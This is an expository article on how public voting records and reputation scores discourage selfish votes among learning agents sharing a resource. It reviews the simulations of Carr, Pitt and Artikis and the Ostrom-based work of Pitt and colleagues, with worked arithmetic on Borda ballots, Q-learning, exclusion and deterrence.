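# Voting Records as Reputation: Discouraging Selfish Votes among Learning Agents

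## Selfish votes, responsible votes and voting records

Members of a group that shares a limited resource can vote on who may use it. They might be residents of a building with a small repair fund, or computer programs that pool their processing time. Each member is both a candidate and a voter, so each has a reason to vote for itself. One remedy is to keep a voting record that all members can see, and to give less support to those who voted only in their own interest.

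### A stock too small for every request

Three agents, A, B and C, are enough to show the problem. (An agent is anything that acts on its own goals, here usually a computer program.) In every round, each agent puts one unit into a common stock and asks for three back, because its work needs three at once. The agents request nine units in total but contribute only three, so the stock can meet one request per round. Each agent then votes for one agent, and any agent with at least two votes gets what it asked for. This minimum number of votes is called the allocation threshold, or τ (tau).

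Suppose that nobody votes for itself and that each agent picks between the other two by tossing a coin. To win, A then needs the votes of both B and C, which it gets one time in four. If A votes for itself, it needs only one more vote, and it gets at least one from B and C three times in four. B and C can no longer win, since each can get at most one vote, the other's. If nobody remembers what A did, B and C will toss their coins again in the next round, and A loses nothing by voting for itself again.

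B and C can reason the same way. Once all three vote for themselves, each has one vote, nobody reaches two, and the stock piles up while no work gets done. If the agents lowered τ to one, all three would collect, and nine units would leave the stock for every three that came in. A reserve of twelve units would last two rounds.

This kind of ruin is usually called the tragedy of the commons. Each user of a shared stock gains by taking more, and together they use it up. *Peer Pressure as a Driver of Adaptation in Agent Societies* (Carr, Pitt and Artikis, 2008) simulates a version in which every agent asks for more than it puts in, and the agents vote on τ and on who collects. The system goes bankrupt if τ is too low, but if τ is too high, so many agents receive nothing that they quit. There is no central enforcer, so any reason for restraint has to come from the other agents.

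### What makes a vote selfish

A selfish vote benefits the voter but harms the group. Carr and colleagues count it as selfish to rank oneself first or to vote repeatedly for a low τ, especially when the stock is short. A responsible vote keeps the stock solvent and ranks the other agents by their conduct. The 2008 paper calls responsible agents "altruistic capitalists", meaning that they put the system's needs before their own but expect some return.

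To rank others by their conduct, agents need to know something about what they did. They can learn this from an agent's voting record, a list of its past votes that other agents can see. An agent's reputation is a judgement or score that the others work out from this record and use when they decide how to treat the agent. Two agents may work out different scores for the same third agent. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, hold that an agent has a reputation only from somebody's point of view, and that there is no objective reputation.

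When agents act on reputations, they create a social constraint, a limit on behaviour that comes from how other agents respond rather than from a central enforcer. (Carr and colleagues use the term more widely, to include physical capabilities, permissions and formal sanctions.) Jøsang (2009) calls a similar idea "soft security". He argues that nobody can write a complete security policy for an open community, so such a community relies on common ethical norms, which trust and reputation systems enforce.

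The harshest response is exclusion, in which an agent loses resources or membership because others stop supporting it. This requires no expulsion order. If B and C both stop voting for A, A has only its own vote and gets nothing when τ is two.

### Plurality and Borda ballots

The three agents above used plurality ballots. Each named a single favourite, so their opinions of the other candidates didn't affect the count. A Borda ballot ranks all the candidates. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines it, first place among k candidates earns k points, second place k − 1, and so on down to one point for last place. With three agents, each ballot gives 3, 2 and 1 points.

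Suppose A ranks itself first, B second and C third. B and C rank each other first. How they fill their remaining two places depends on whether they take A's record into account.

| | B and C ignore A's record | B and C act on A's record |
|---|---|---|
| A's ballot | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| B's ballot | C, A, B | C, B, A |
| C's ballot | B, A, C | B, C, A |
| Plurality votes | A 1, B 1, C 1 | A 1, B 1, C 1 |
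| Borda points | A 7, B 6, C 5 | A 5, B 7, C 6 |

If τ is seven points, A collects in the left-hand column and B collects in the right-hand one. The plurality count is the same three-way tie in both columns, because B and C never ranked A first and so had no first-place vote to take away from it. With a Borda ballot, they can rank A lower while each still ranks its favourite first.

A's own ballot also affects the scores. If A had ranked B first, C second and itself last, and B and C had ignored its record, A would have had five points and B would have won with seven. A gained two points by voting for itself but lost them when B and C responded.

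### Strategic voting is a different problem

Ranked ballots also let voters misstate their preferences. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), three voters rank four candidates by Borda's method. One voter's true order is W, X, Y, Z, and the other two have X, W, Y, Z, so X wins with eleven points to ten for W. If the first voter moves X to the bottom of the ballot, X falls to nine points and W wins. The tactic fails if the other two notice and rank W lower in response. Jean-Charles de Borda, the eighteenth-century Frenchman behind the method, reportedly answered complaints about such voting by saying that he had meant the method for honest people.

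This is strategic voting, in which a voter submits a ranking other than its true one to get a result it prefers. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that almost no voting rule is free of it. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to any rule that accepts every possible combination of rankings, always picks exactly one winner, and can elect at least three different candidates. Under such a rule, either one voter dictates the outcome or, for some combination of rankings, a voter can get a winner it likes better by submitting a false ranking. The theorem does not establish how often such opportunities arise or whether a voter could find them, which may take detailed knowledge of everyone else's preferences and a lot of computation.

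Carr and colleagues credit this point to Arrow's impossibility theorem, which is a different result. Kenneth Arrow proved that, with more than two alternatives, no method of combining individual rankings into a collective ranking can meet five modest-looking conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that strategic voting played no part in his presentation of the theorem. The error doesn't affect the 2008 simulation, because the temptation to vote selfishly there follows from the pay-offs alone, just as A gained by voting for itself in the opening example.

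A selfish vote does not have to be strategic either. An agent that wants the resources votes sincerely when it ranks itself first. The vote on τ is a clearer example. Gibbard and Satterthwaite's result has an exception for choices along a line, where each voter has one favourite value and likes other values less the further they are from it. If the group then adopts the median proposal, no voter gains by misstating its favourite. But an agent whose favourite τ is zero will sincerely vote for zero, and if most agents are like that, the median will be zero and the agents will empty the stock.

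Strategic votes can be harmless. In the 2000 United States presidential election, some supporters of Ralph Nader, who had little chance of winning, voted for Al Gore because they preferred him to George W. Bush. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political theorists Keith Dowding and Martin van Hees call this sincere manipulation and see nothing troubling in it, because the voter prefers the compromise to the likely alternative.

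Anyone can use the ballot and the state of the stock to check whether an agent ranked itself first or voted to hand out resources that the group did not have. To identify a strategic voter, however, an observer would have to know the voter's true preferences, which are not on the ballot.

### How an agent learns that a vote has stopped paying

Loss of support can change an agent's votes only if the agent adjusts to results. In simulations it often does so by Q-learning. The agent keeps an estimate, Q, of the return from each action it can take, and it chooses the action with the higher estimate. After each round it moves the estimate for the action it took part of the way towards the reward r that it received:

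new Q = old Q + α × (r − old Q)

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, fixes how far the estimate moves. Say that α is 0.2, that collecting resources counts as a reward of 1 and going without as 0, and that the agent starts with an estimate of 0.60 for voting selfishly and 0.40 for voting responsibly. It votes selfishly. The others withhold their support, it gets nothing, and its estimate for selfish voting falls to 0.48. A second refusal brings it down to 0.384. Responsible voting now has the higher estimate, so the agent tries that, and if it collects, the estimate for responsible voting rises from 0.40 to 0.52. (Where an agent moves between different situations, the update also counts a discounted estimate of what the next situation is worth.)

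An agent that always takes the action with the higher estimate may never find out that the other action has become better, so programmers often make it choose at random once in a while.

This arithmetic does not include the other agents. In *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, Claus and Boutilier distinguish learners that ignore other agents from learners that estimate the value of joint actions and the strategies of their counterparts. The agent in the example is the first kind. It has no representation of its reputation, and B and C affect it only through the rewards it collects or misses.

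### A score for a voting record

B and C, for their part, need some way to turn a list of votes into a ranking. The simplest standard method is the beta score, which takes its name from the beta distribution in statistics:

score = (a + good) / (a + b + good + bad)

Here "good" and "bad" are the numbers of good and bad acts on record, and a and b set the starting value. Jøsang and Ismail in effect set both to 1, which starts a newcomer at 0.5. An agent with seven responsible votes and one selfish vote then scores (1 + 7) / (1 + 1 + 7 + 1), or 0.8. The score estimates the chance that the agent's next vote will be responsible if it keeps behaving as it has. Larger values of a and b give the starting value more weight, so the score changes more slowly as votes come in.

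Jøsang and Ismail designed the score for online trade, where the good and bad marks come from other people's reports. Many traders never report, few like to report anything bad, and some reports are false. A public ballot avoids much of this trouble because the vote itself is the evidence. But an agent with a bad record can still take a new name and start again, a weakness Jøsang and Ismail also point out.

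Agents also change their behavior, so Jøsang and Ismail add a forgetting factor between 0 and 1, which reduces the weight of old marks each time a new one arrives. At 1, old marks keep their full weight, and at 0, only the latest mark counts. A low factor lets a reformed agent recover its reputation quickly, but it also lets a selfish agent repair its score with a few good votes.

### Identifying, deterring and reforming selfish voters

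A group might keep voting records to identify selfish voters, deter selfish votes, or reform the agents that cast them. Success at one of these aims is poor evidence of success at another.

To identify selfish voters accurately, the group has to tell them apart from responsible voters and from newcomers about whom it knows little. A good score can be misleading. Jøsang and Ismail recount how three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for US$135,805. Two of them had good ratings, which they had built up by praising each other and making honest sales first.

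Even a perfectly accurate voting record deters nobody if the other agents never act on it, and acting on it may not be enough. In the Borda example, B and C took away only what A had gained, so A ended up no worse off than if it had voted responsibly. To make responsible voting the better choice, they would have to take away more or keep A at a disadvantage for longer. Deterrence in the full sense also requires an agent that foresees the loss. The Q-learner above cannot do this, because its estimates change only after it has voted selfishly and lost out.

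Reforming means getting an agent that already votes selfishly to vote responsibly. Carr and colleagues speak of an initially selfish agent being "rehabilitated". This requires an agent that can learn, and it requires forgiveness, meaning that the others restore their support once the agent begins to vote responsibly. A group can protect its stock without forgiveness by excluding the offender for good. But if B and C had kept refusing the Q-learner after it changed its vote, its estimate for responsible voting would have dropped from 0.40 to 0.32, below its estimate of 0.384 for selfish voting, and it would have voted for itself again in the next round.

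## The 2008 simulation of agents who allocate resources by vote

Carr and colleagues designed their simulation with networks of independent computer programs in mind. These programs may have conflicting goals, and they come and go. In the slides for their conference talk, they describe two options for programs that have too few resources to go round. The programs can each grab what they want and ruin the group, or they can form a committee with rules, as people do. The simulation tests such a committee by starting with a group of responsible voters and adding selfish ones, to see whether the group survives and whether the newcomers change.

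### The bank and the four phases

The agents' common stock is a bank, whose balance can drop below zero. Carr and colleagues fixed the sizes of the agents' offers and requests for the whole simulation. Each round, or cycle, has four phases:

1. The agents propose and vote on a value for τ.
2. They make their offers and requests, and each agent works out a reputation for every other agent.
3. Each agent ranks the candidates on a ballot. Any agent with at least τ points receives everything it requested.
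4. The bank's balance changes accordingly, and each agent updates its satisfaction and its estimates of what selfish and responsible voting bring in.

A chair calls the agents together, counts the ballots and announces the winners. The chair punishes nobody, so the system still has no central enforcer, but the agents rely on it to count honestly. Each agent is sometimes absent, following a random pattern that keeps the number of agents present steady. An agent that signs up for a cycle must contribute whether or not it wins anything.

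Carr and colleagues do not give the amounts, but an example shows why τ is hard to set. Suppose fifteen agents each offer one unit and request three. The bank takes in fifteen units, enough to fill five requests. If nine agents reach τ, the bank gives out 27 units and loses twelve in a single cycle. If only two reach it, nine units are left over and thirteen agents get nothing. After enough cycles like that, they quit and the bank loses their contributions. The right τ is one that about five agents reach. Because it changes with the number of agents present and the spread of points among them, the agents vote on it every cycle.

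### Agreeing on a threshold

The vote on τ has two rounds. In the first, each agent proposes a value, and in the second, the agents choose between the two most popular proposals. The second round prevents responsible voters from losing just because they split their support. If ten responsible agents made four different proposals, none with more than three backers, and five selfish agents all proposed zero, zero would win a single-round vote. In a run-off between zero and the most popular responsible proposal, the ten responsible agents could unite and win by ten votes to five. If most agents were selfish, zero would still win the run-off.

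To make a sensible proposal, a responsible agent needs to know what τ should have been in past cycles. After every vote on recipients, the chair ranks the agents by points and hypothetically grants their requests from the top down until the available resources run out. The score of the last agent served becomes that cycle's best τ. If fifteen units are available and each agent requests three, this is the score of the fifth-ranked agent.

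Each agent also has a set of predictors, which are formulas that turn the best values of past cycles into a forecast. Every predictor is a weighted average with random weights. If a₁, a₂ and so on are the past values, and x₁, x₂ and so on are random numbers between 0 and 1, then

weight of aᵢ = xᵢ / (sum of all the x's)

forecast = sum of (weight of aᵢ × aᵢ)

If the past values are 40, 44 and 36, a predictor with the random weights 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6 forecasts 39.3, and one with 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 forecasts 42.4. When the chair publishes the latest best value, each agent checks its predictors against it and ranks the more accurate ones higher.

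The random weights keep the agents from all making the same forecast. Carr and colleagues took this idea from the economist W. Brian Arthur, who introduced the El Farol problem in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (1994). El Farol is a bar in Santa Fe that had Irish music on Thursday nights. Arthur's *The El Farol Bar Problem* explains that people went if they expected few others to be there and stayed home if they expected a crowd. If they all used the same forecast, it would be wrong, because everyone would go when it predicted few people and stay home when it predicted a crowd.

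A mixture of predictors corrects itself. Futility Closet's *The Bar Problem* (2022) quotes a passage in which Arthur supposes that 70 percent of the predictors forecast attendance above 60 for some time. Only about 30 people would then turn up, which would discredit those predictors and favour the ones that forecast close to 30.

The parallel with τ is looser than Carr and colleagues suggest. If everyone forecasts an empty bar, they all go and the forecast is wrong, but if every responsible agent proposes a τ of 40, τ becomes 40, which may well be the right value. Varied predictors are still useful, because agents that shared a single formula would all make the same mistake at once. But the variety also splits the responsible vote, which is the problem the two-round vote has to solve.

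### Marking an agent as selfish

Votes on τ are public, and the agents judge one another by them. An agent counts as selfish if it votes for τ = 0 while the bank is in debt, and as responsible otherwise. Responsible agents never vote this way, so none is ever mistaken for a selfish one. Carr and colleagues chose this clear sign to test whether reputation works when the information behind it is flawless. They also wanted agents to recognise selfishness quickly, since an agent that returns after an absence may face newcomers it knows nothing about.

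The rule detects only some of what their definition of selfish behaviour covers. It misses an agent's decision to rank itself first, and a vote for zero while the bank is in credit. The selfish agents always vote for the lowest τ available, so the rule detects them in the first cycle of debt, but it cannot distinguish them from other agents before then.

### Ranking the candidates

The agents vote on recipients using a version of the Borda ballot that gives points only to the top half of the list. First place earns x points, where x is about half the number of agents, and everyone below place x gets nothing. The count ignores repeated names and penalises incomplete lists. A responsible agent ranks the others by reputation and shuffles those with equal reputations, so that nobody gains from a fixed order.

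To estimate roughly how much this can matter, suppose there are ten responsible agents and five selfish ones, and x is eight, so each ballot is worth 36 points in total. The selfish agents rank themselves first and fill the other places at random. The responsible agents either ignore reputations and rank everyone at random, themselves included, or put the five selfish agents at the bottom. The average scores are as follows.

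| | Responsible agents ignore reputations | Responsible agents put selfish agents last |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish agent | 40 | 16 |
| Responsible agent | 34 | 46 |

In the right-hand column, a selfish agent gets eight of its sixteen points from its own ballot and the remaining eight from the other selfish agents, which ignore its record when they rank it.

Carr and colleagues rejected plurality ballots, on which each agent casts a fixed number of votes, because they found that selfish voting was nearly always advantageous. If every agent has two votes, candidates receive an average of two votes each, and the τ that keeps the bank stable stays near two. An agent can therefore reach τ by giving itself both of its votes. In their slides, they add that plurality ballots give agents too little information to judge one another, and that losing a few votes is too weak a punishment. They publish no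 figures from the plurality runs.

### Learning from refusals

Each agent keeps one estimate for selfish voting and one for responsible voting. The learner has only one state, so it does not take the bank's balance into account. An agent therefore cannot learn to vote responsibly when the bank is nearly empty and selfishly when it is full.

At first some agents switched rapidly back and forth between the two actions. Carr and colleagues tried to cure this with delayed Q-learning, a method from Strehl, Li and colleagues (2006), in *PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. An agent that uses it waits until it has tried an action m times before it revises its estimate:

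new Q = average over the m tries of (r + γV) + ε

The reward r is again 1 or 0. V is the higher of the agent's two estimates at the time, the discount factor γ (between 0 and 1) sets how much future rewards count, and ε is a small bonus. If the new estimate differs from the old one by 2ε or less, the agent discards it. Then it starts collecting new results.

One or two unlucky cycles can no longer make an agent change its votes. For example, when γ is 0, which leaves out the future, m is 5 and ε is 0.05, an agent with an estimate of 0.60 for selfish voting might collect in two cycles out of five. Its new estimate would be 0.40 + 0.05, or 0.45, which the agent would accept because the change is more than 0.10. If it had collected in three cycles, the result would have been 0.65, too close to the old estimate to be accepted.

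In the original method, every estimate starts at its highest possible value, and updates can only lower it. The learner always takes the action with the highest estimate. An action's estimate stays high until the learner has tried the action often enough to justify lowering it, so the learner eventually tries everything that might be worthwhile. Strehl and colleagues proved that, with high probability, such a learner acts almost as well as possible on all but a limited number of steps, and that this number grows roughly in proportion to the number of states times the number of actions.

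Carr and colleagues kept the rule of always taking the action with the higher estimate, but they let estimates rise as well as fall. They also started responsible agents with a higher estimate for responsible voting and selfish agents with a higher estimate for selfish voting. The proof does not cover this version. It also assumes an environment with fixed rules, whereas here the other agents change their behaviour too.

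The starting values also mean that the original ten agents might keep voting responsibly even if selfish voting would have been better for them, because they try selfish voting only if responsible voting does worse than expected.

### Satisfaction and leaving

Agents also keep a satisfaction score, σ (sigma), between 0 and 1. It plays no part in learning, but it shows how an agent is doing overall, and a dissatisfied agent may leave. After each cycle it changes in one of two ways:

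σ becomes σ + (1 − σ)α if the agent collected resources

σ becomes σ − σβ if it did not

The rates α and β set how quickly satisfaction rises and falls. With both at 0.1, an agent at 0.5 moves up to 0.55 or down to 0.45, and seven refusals in a row cut its satisfaction by more than half.

An agent that collects in a share p of all cycles ends up with a satisfaction of around pα / (pα + (1 − p)β). If it collects in a third of cycles, its satisfaction is about one third when α and β are equal, and two thirds when α is four times β. An agent can therefore have high satisfaction without collecting often. Carr and colleagues give neither the values of α and β nor the satisfaction level at which an agent leaves, so their satisfaction curves are best for comparing agents within a run.

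### Ten responsible agents and five selfish newcomers

Carr and colleagues started with ten responsible agents and let them run alone until cycle 3,000, when five selfish agents joined. The run continued to about cycle 6,000, and the satisfaction of the original ten stayed stable throughout. Four of the newcomers soon began to vote responsibly. Their reputations improved, the others ranked them higher, and their satisfaction rose.

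The fifth newcomer, agent 13, never changed. The other agents gave it the benefit of the doubt for a while, but gradually recognised it as selfish and stopped supporting it. It received no more resources, its satisfaction collapsed, and it left.

Carr and colleagues do not explain why agent 13 held out when four others with the same learning method did not. One possible reason is the update rule. When an agent votes selfishly and gets nothing, r is 0 and V equals Q, its estimate for selfish voting, as long as that is the higher of its two estimates. The new estimate is then γQ + ε, a drop of (1 − γ)Q − ε. The agent accepts the change only if this drop is more than 2ε, which requires Q to be greater than 3ε / (1 − γ).

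If γ is 0.5 and ε is 0.05, that limit is 0.3. An estimate of 0.60 for selfish voting falls to 0.35 and then to 0.225, where it stays because the next drop would be too small to count. If the agent's estimate for responsible voting is 0.20, it will keep voting selfishly even though it never receives anything. Carr and colleagues do not give their values for m, γ and ε, so nobody can tell whether this happened to agent 13. But the example shows that refusing an agent everything does not guarantee that it will reform, even if it can learn.

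Carr and colleagues show another run in their slides, in which all five newcomers reformed. They also mention several runs with fifty agents in a footnote to the paper, but say only that the system behaved the same way.

Carr and colleagues present single runs because a selfish agent can reform and blend in, or leave, at any time, and they argue that averages would hide the interesting details. This is a fair point about satisfaction curves, but they could still have counted how many newcomers reformed over many runs and how long they took. Without such a count, we can't tell whether "four out of five" was typical or lucky.

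### A larger simulation with a looser rule

*Engineering Societies in the Agents World IX* (Artikis, Picard and Vercouter, 2009), the conference proceedings, included a revised version of the paper with new experiments. Carr, Pitt and Artikis now started with fifty responsible agents and added five newcomers at cycle 3,000. The newcomers were responsible in one run and permanently selfish in another. In two further runs they were learners, either on their own or with "gossip", telling one another how their votes had turned out. The learners averaged the past rewards of each action and sometimes chose at random, so they tried both responsible and selfish voting.

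The test for selfishness also changed. An agent now divides the difference between its own vote on τ and another agent's by the larger of the two, and treats the other agent as selfish if the result is above 0.4. An agent that votes for a τ of 40 would accept a vote for 25 (a ratio of 0.375) but not one for 20 (0.5). It would also reject a vote for 70 (0.43), even though a high τ is hardly greedy. An agent judged selfish counts as responsible again as soon as its votes come back into range.

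Even responsible newcomers struggled until the established agents accepted them. Learners without gossip took until about cycle 5,000 to become indistinguishable from the original fifty. Learners with gossip fit in much faster, seemingly about as quickly as newcomers that were responsible from the start.

The permanently selfish newcomers did badly until around cycle 4,500, when their satisfaction rose sharply. The bank had built up a surplus by then, so the best τ was low, and agents that always voted for a low τ looked much like responsible ones. This did little harm while the surplus lasted, but it let selfish agents do well without changing.

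The original agents' satisfaction rose slightly when the selfish newcomers arrived, because excluded agents still contribute to the bank and get nothing back, which leaves more for the others to share. Agents in a group like this benefit from excluding others, so they would have a reason to keep refusing an agent after it had reformed. The simulated agents never do this, because their designers programmed them to forgive.

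### What the runs leave open

Neither version includes a run in which the agents ignored the voting record, so it is unclear how much of the newcomers' reform came from the record and how much from the rest of the design. The rough calculation above suggests that selfish agents would have come out ahead without the record, 40 points to 34, but it rests on simple assumptions and can't replace such a run.

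All the published runs also start with a large responsible majority, of two to one in 2008 and ten to one in 2009. Carr and colleagues describe the setting as having a strong moral pretext. Since the side with more voters wins the run-off on τ, the runs show only that a group which already votes responsibly can absorb a few newcomers, and not how responsible voting might take hold among agents that are mostly selfish.

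Selfish agents are also unusually easy to identify. Every vote on τ is public, and in the 2008 version one type of vote is enough to show whether an agent is selfish. The 2009 version used a looser rule, and selfish agents became hard to tell apart from responsible ones as soon as the bank had a surplus. Both simulations treat each agent as wholly selfish or wholly responsible at any given moment, and the authors left agents that only tend to be selfish for later work.

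Enforcement also takes no extra effort, because a responsible agent has to fill in a ballot anyway and can put a selfish agent at the bottom. In Robert Axelrod's norms game, on which Carr and colleagues partly modelled their simulation, punishing others lowers the punisher's own score. Carr and colleagues say that their conclusion holds only if enforcement takes few or no resources. They expect that a large society might need central registers of reputation and something like a police force, which would take far more.

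### Paying for monitoring

The 2008 simulation grew out of an earlier paper by Carr and Pitt, in which agents also received resources by vote and could change the voting rules. According to slides by Carr and colleagues, that paper showed that a population of responsible agents could keep the system stable. Pitt and Artikis later studied a group that has to spend resources to find out who is breaking the rules, and published the results with Julia Schaumeier in 2012 in *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*.

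Their starting point was the work of Elinor Ostrom, who had studied communities in Spain, Switzerland, Japan and the United States that managed shared resources themselves. She identified eight principles that such arrangements tended to follow when they lasted. Pitt and colleagues translated six of them into formal logic and tested them in a simulation:

1. It is clear who may use the resource.
2. The rules for using it suit local conditions.
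3. The people who live under the rules have a say in changing them.
4. The users, or monitors who answer to them, keep watch on the resource and on how people use it.
5. Penalties start small and grow with repeated offences.
6. There is a quick and cheap way to settle disputes.

In the simulation, 100 members share a pool that holds up to 10,000 units, and 20 outsiders may try to take from it. The pool refills at every step at a rate that changes every 50 steps. A run lasts 500 steps unless the pool empties or the last member leaves. Agents offend by taking more than their share, so the monitors track what agents take, whereas the 2008 agents tracked votes.

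The third principle does involve voting. At every step, members can choose between a queue, in which those at the front receive everything they ask for, and rationing, in which everyone is limited to an equal share. When members made this choice and all of them kept to the rules, the pool survived in all 100 runs. When an outside authority chose, even with strict checks on outsiders, only about a fifth of the runs lasted more than twice the roughly 140 steps that groups with fewer principles managed. Pitt and colleagues credit the members' ability to choose a method that suited their needs. But the outside authority reviewed its choice only once every fifty steps, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of who chose from the effect of how often they chose.

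To test monitoring, Pitt and colleagues deducted 50 units from the pool for each check on a member. Checking ten percent of the members at every step uses about 500 units per step, and checking one percent uses about 50. By comparison, the members together request roughly 4,500 units per step when they use the queue. In some runs, half of the members were willing to take up to twenty percent more than their share, and an agent lost its membership the first time a monitor caught it.

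Pitt and colleagues measured welfare as the total amount that agents took from the pool over a run. The theoretical maximum was 2,002 thousand units.

| Welfare, in thousands of units | No checks on members | 1% checked per step | 10% checked per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All members keep to the rules | 1,987 | 1,829 | 405 |
| Half are willing to take too much | 606 | 734 | 1,306 |

When every member kept to the rules, frequent checks emptied the pool before step 150 in every run, while groups without checks never ran out. When half of the members were willing to cheat, all the groups without checks ran out before step 160. Occasional checks hardly helped, since almost 95 percent of the groups with them ran out by step 175 and the rest by step 410. With frequent checks, 30 percent ran out before step 175 and the rest never did.

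A group therefore needs some idea of how many cheats it has before deciding how much to spend on catching them. Pitt and colleagues conclude that Ostrom's principles are both necessary and sufficient for a lasting institution. Their results do not support so general a claim, because a group of honest members did best without monitoring. Elsewhere in the paper they say, more carefully, that the right principles depend on how the members behave.

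### Small penalties before exclusion

Pitt and colleagues tested graduated sanctions, the fifth principle, in a harder setting. Half of the members were again willing to take too much, and five percent of all members took more or less than they meant to. Without monitoring, the pool ran dry before step 140 in four fifths of the runs, and welfare was 765 thousand units. Frequent checks with exclusion for a first offence raised welfare to 1 million units, and very few pools ran dry. But each group lost far more members than the fifty who had been willing to cheat, so honest members were losing their places over mistakes.

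With graduated sanctions, a first offence barred a member from making requests for five steps, a second for ten and a third for fifteen. The member had to leave only after these three suspensions. Welfare rose to 1,537 thousand units, no pool ran dry, and many more members stayed. An agent that came back from a suspension could also decide to follow the rules more closely. The gain therefore depends partly on the agents' willingness to learn from a suspension, which Pitt and colleagues built in.

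They then let members appeal to have a penalty lifted if no monitor had reported them during the previous thirty steps. More members stayed in the group and welfare rose slightly to 1,581 thousand units, but a few pools were depleted early. Some agents that had cheated on purpose won their appeals, which made them less inclined to change.

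## When a voting record makes responsible voting pay

Carr and colleagues always started with a responsible majority, and their agents always used the voting record. An invented example with a smaller group, simple enough to work out by hand, shows what changes without the record or with fewer responsible voters.

### Six agents and three places on the ballot

Six agents each rank three candidates from the group, who get 3, 2 and 1 points. Each ballot is worth six points, so the average score is always six. Selfish agents rank themselves first and fill the other two places at random. Responsible agents never rank themselves. They put agents with clean records first, in random order, and give any remaining places to selfish agents. If there is no voting record, they rank three of the other five agents at random.

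Suppose that four of the six are responsible. Without a record, each responsible agent spreads its six points over five others, an average of 1.2 each. A selfish agent keeps three points and spreads the other three, an average of 0.6 each. The average scores are:

selfish agent: 3 + 0.6 + (4 × 1.2) = 8.4

responsible agent: (3 × 1.2) + (2 × 0.6) = 4.8

With a record, the responsible agents have just enough clean candidates to fill their ballots, so they give all their points to one another. Each gets an average of two points from each of the other three:

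selfish agent: 3 + 0.6 = 3.6

responsible agent: (3 × 2) + (2 × 0.6) = 7.2

If there are fewer responsible agents, they run out of clean candidates and have to give some points to selfish ones. The averages with a record are then as follows.

| Responsible agents in the group | Average for a responsible agent | Average for a selfish agent |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.2 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 6.3 |
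| 1 | 3.0 | 6.6 |

### The tipping point

An agent that switches how it votes changes the make-up of the group, so it can't decide how to vote just by comparing the two columns. A selfish agent in a group with two responsible members averages 6.3 points. If it started voting responsibly, the group would have three responsible members and the agent would average 6.8. The next table compares an agent's two options for each possible mix of the other five agents, once its record reflects its choice.

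| Responsible agents among the other five | If it votes responsibly | If it votes selfishly |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 6.6 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 7.2 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 6.8 | 6.3 |
| 1 | 5.4 | 6.6 |
| 0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |

An agent scores more by voting responsibly only if at least two of the others are responsible. An agent that turns selfish in an all-responsible group drops from 6 points to 3, and one that becomes responsible alone in an all-selfish group also loses 3 points. Both states are therefore stable, and a group that starts out all selfish stays that way unless at least three agents switch together.

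Near the tipping point, the outcome also depends on how agents learn. In a group with two responsible members, an agent that copies whoever is doing best will become selfish, since selfish agents average 6.3 points and responsible ones 5.4. But a selfish agent that tries both options for long enough will find that it scores higher by voting responsibly. The 2008 agents learned from their own results, whereas most evolutionary models assume that agents copy more successful ones.

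The vote on τ puts a responsible minority at a further disadvantage, because a selfish majority can set τ to zero. Every agent then collects regardless of its score, so a bad record carries no penalty until the stock runs out. Three responsible agents out of six are enough for responsible voting to earn more points than selfish voting, but they can only tie a vote on τ, so they need a fourth to be sure of keeping it above zero.

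### Points that do not reach τ

The same arithmetic helps explain why Carr and colleagues had so much trouble with plurality ballots. Suppose each of the six agents has one point to give. Without a record, selfish agents in a group with four responsible members would average 1.8 points and responsible ones 0.6. With a record, the responsible agents give their points to one another, so they average one point each if there are at least two of them. Each selfish agent gives its point to itself and also has one. The record therefore removes the advantage of a selfish vote but cannot make it a disadvantage.

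Points matter only if they reach τ, so agents with the same average can have different chances of collecting. With four responsible agents and a τ of one, a selfish agent collects in every round. A responsible agent collects in about 70 percent of rounds, because in the rest the other three all vote for someone else. If τ is two, a selfish agent never collects, while a responsible one collects in about 26 percent of rounds. In the 2008 plurality runs, the best τ was usually low enough for an agent to elect itself.

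The ballot with three places has a similar weakness when τ is low. With four responsible agents and a record, a selfish agent scores between three and five points. When τ is six, it never collects, while a responsible agent collects in about 82 percent of rounds. When τ is three, everyone collects, so the record makes no difference. Something like this happened in the 2009 simulation, when a surplus in the bank lowered τ and the permanently selfish agents prospered.

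### The first selfish vote

So far, each agent's record has matched its behaviour. But an agent with a clean record has more to gain from voting selfishly, because the others do not yet know that it does so. In a group of six responsible agents, each averages six points. If one of them ranks itself first, it still averages six points from the others and gives itself three more, for a total of nine.

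After that, each of the other five has four candidates with clean records for three places, so it gives the offender nothing. If the offender goes back to voting responsibly, it scores zero until the others forgive it.

Whether this deters the agent depends on three things. Let q be the probability that the others detect the selfish vote, k the number of rounds for which they exclude the agent, and d its discount factor, or what a point in the next round is worth to it compared with a point now. A selfish vote gains three points and risks six in each round of exclusion, so deterrence requires

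3 < 6q(d + d² + … + dᵏ)

When d is 0.9, q must exceed about 0.56 if exclusion lasts one round, but only 0.14 if it lasts five. Long exclusion can therefore make up for poor detection, but only if the agent cares about the future. When d is 0.5, q must exceed 0.52 with five rounds of exclusion, and 0.5 even if exclusion is permanent.

Public ballots should make q high, but only if the other agents treat a selfish vote as an offence. The 2008 rule ignored how agents ranked themselves, so an agent that voted sensibly on τ could have ranked itself first and still had a q of zero.

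The formula also assumes that the offender votes responsibly while it waits. If exclusion lasts a fixed number of rounds however the agent votes, the agent can rank itself first throughout and score three points a round. It then loses only three points per round, so q has to be twice as high. A single round of exclusion would then not deter an agent with a d of 0.9, even if detection were certain.

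### How long exclusion should last

The others can avoid that problem by restoring their support only after k responsible votes in a row. But this makes reform expensive. An excluded agent earns three points a round by ranking itself first and nothing by voting responsibly. If the others see every vote, reform means k rounds at zero followed by six points a round, while carrying on means three points a round for good. Reform is the better choice only if

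dᵏ > ½

For an agent with a d of 0.9, this holds for up to six rounds. If the others demand seven, the agent does better to stay selfish. A more patient agent, with a d of 0.99, would accept up to 68 rounds.

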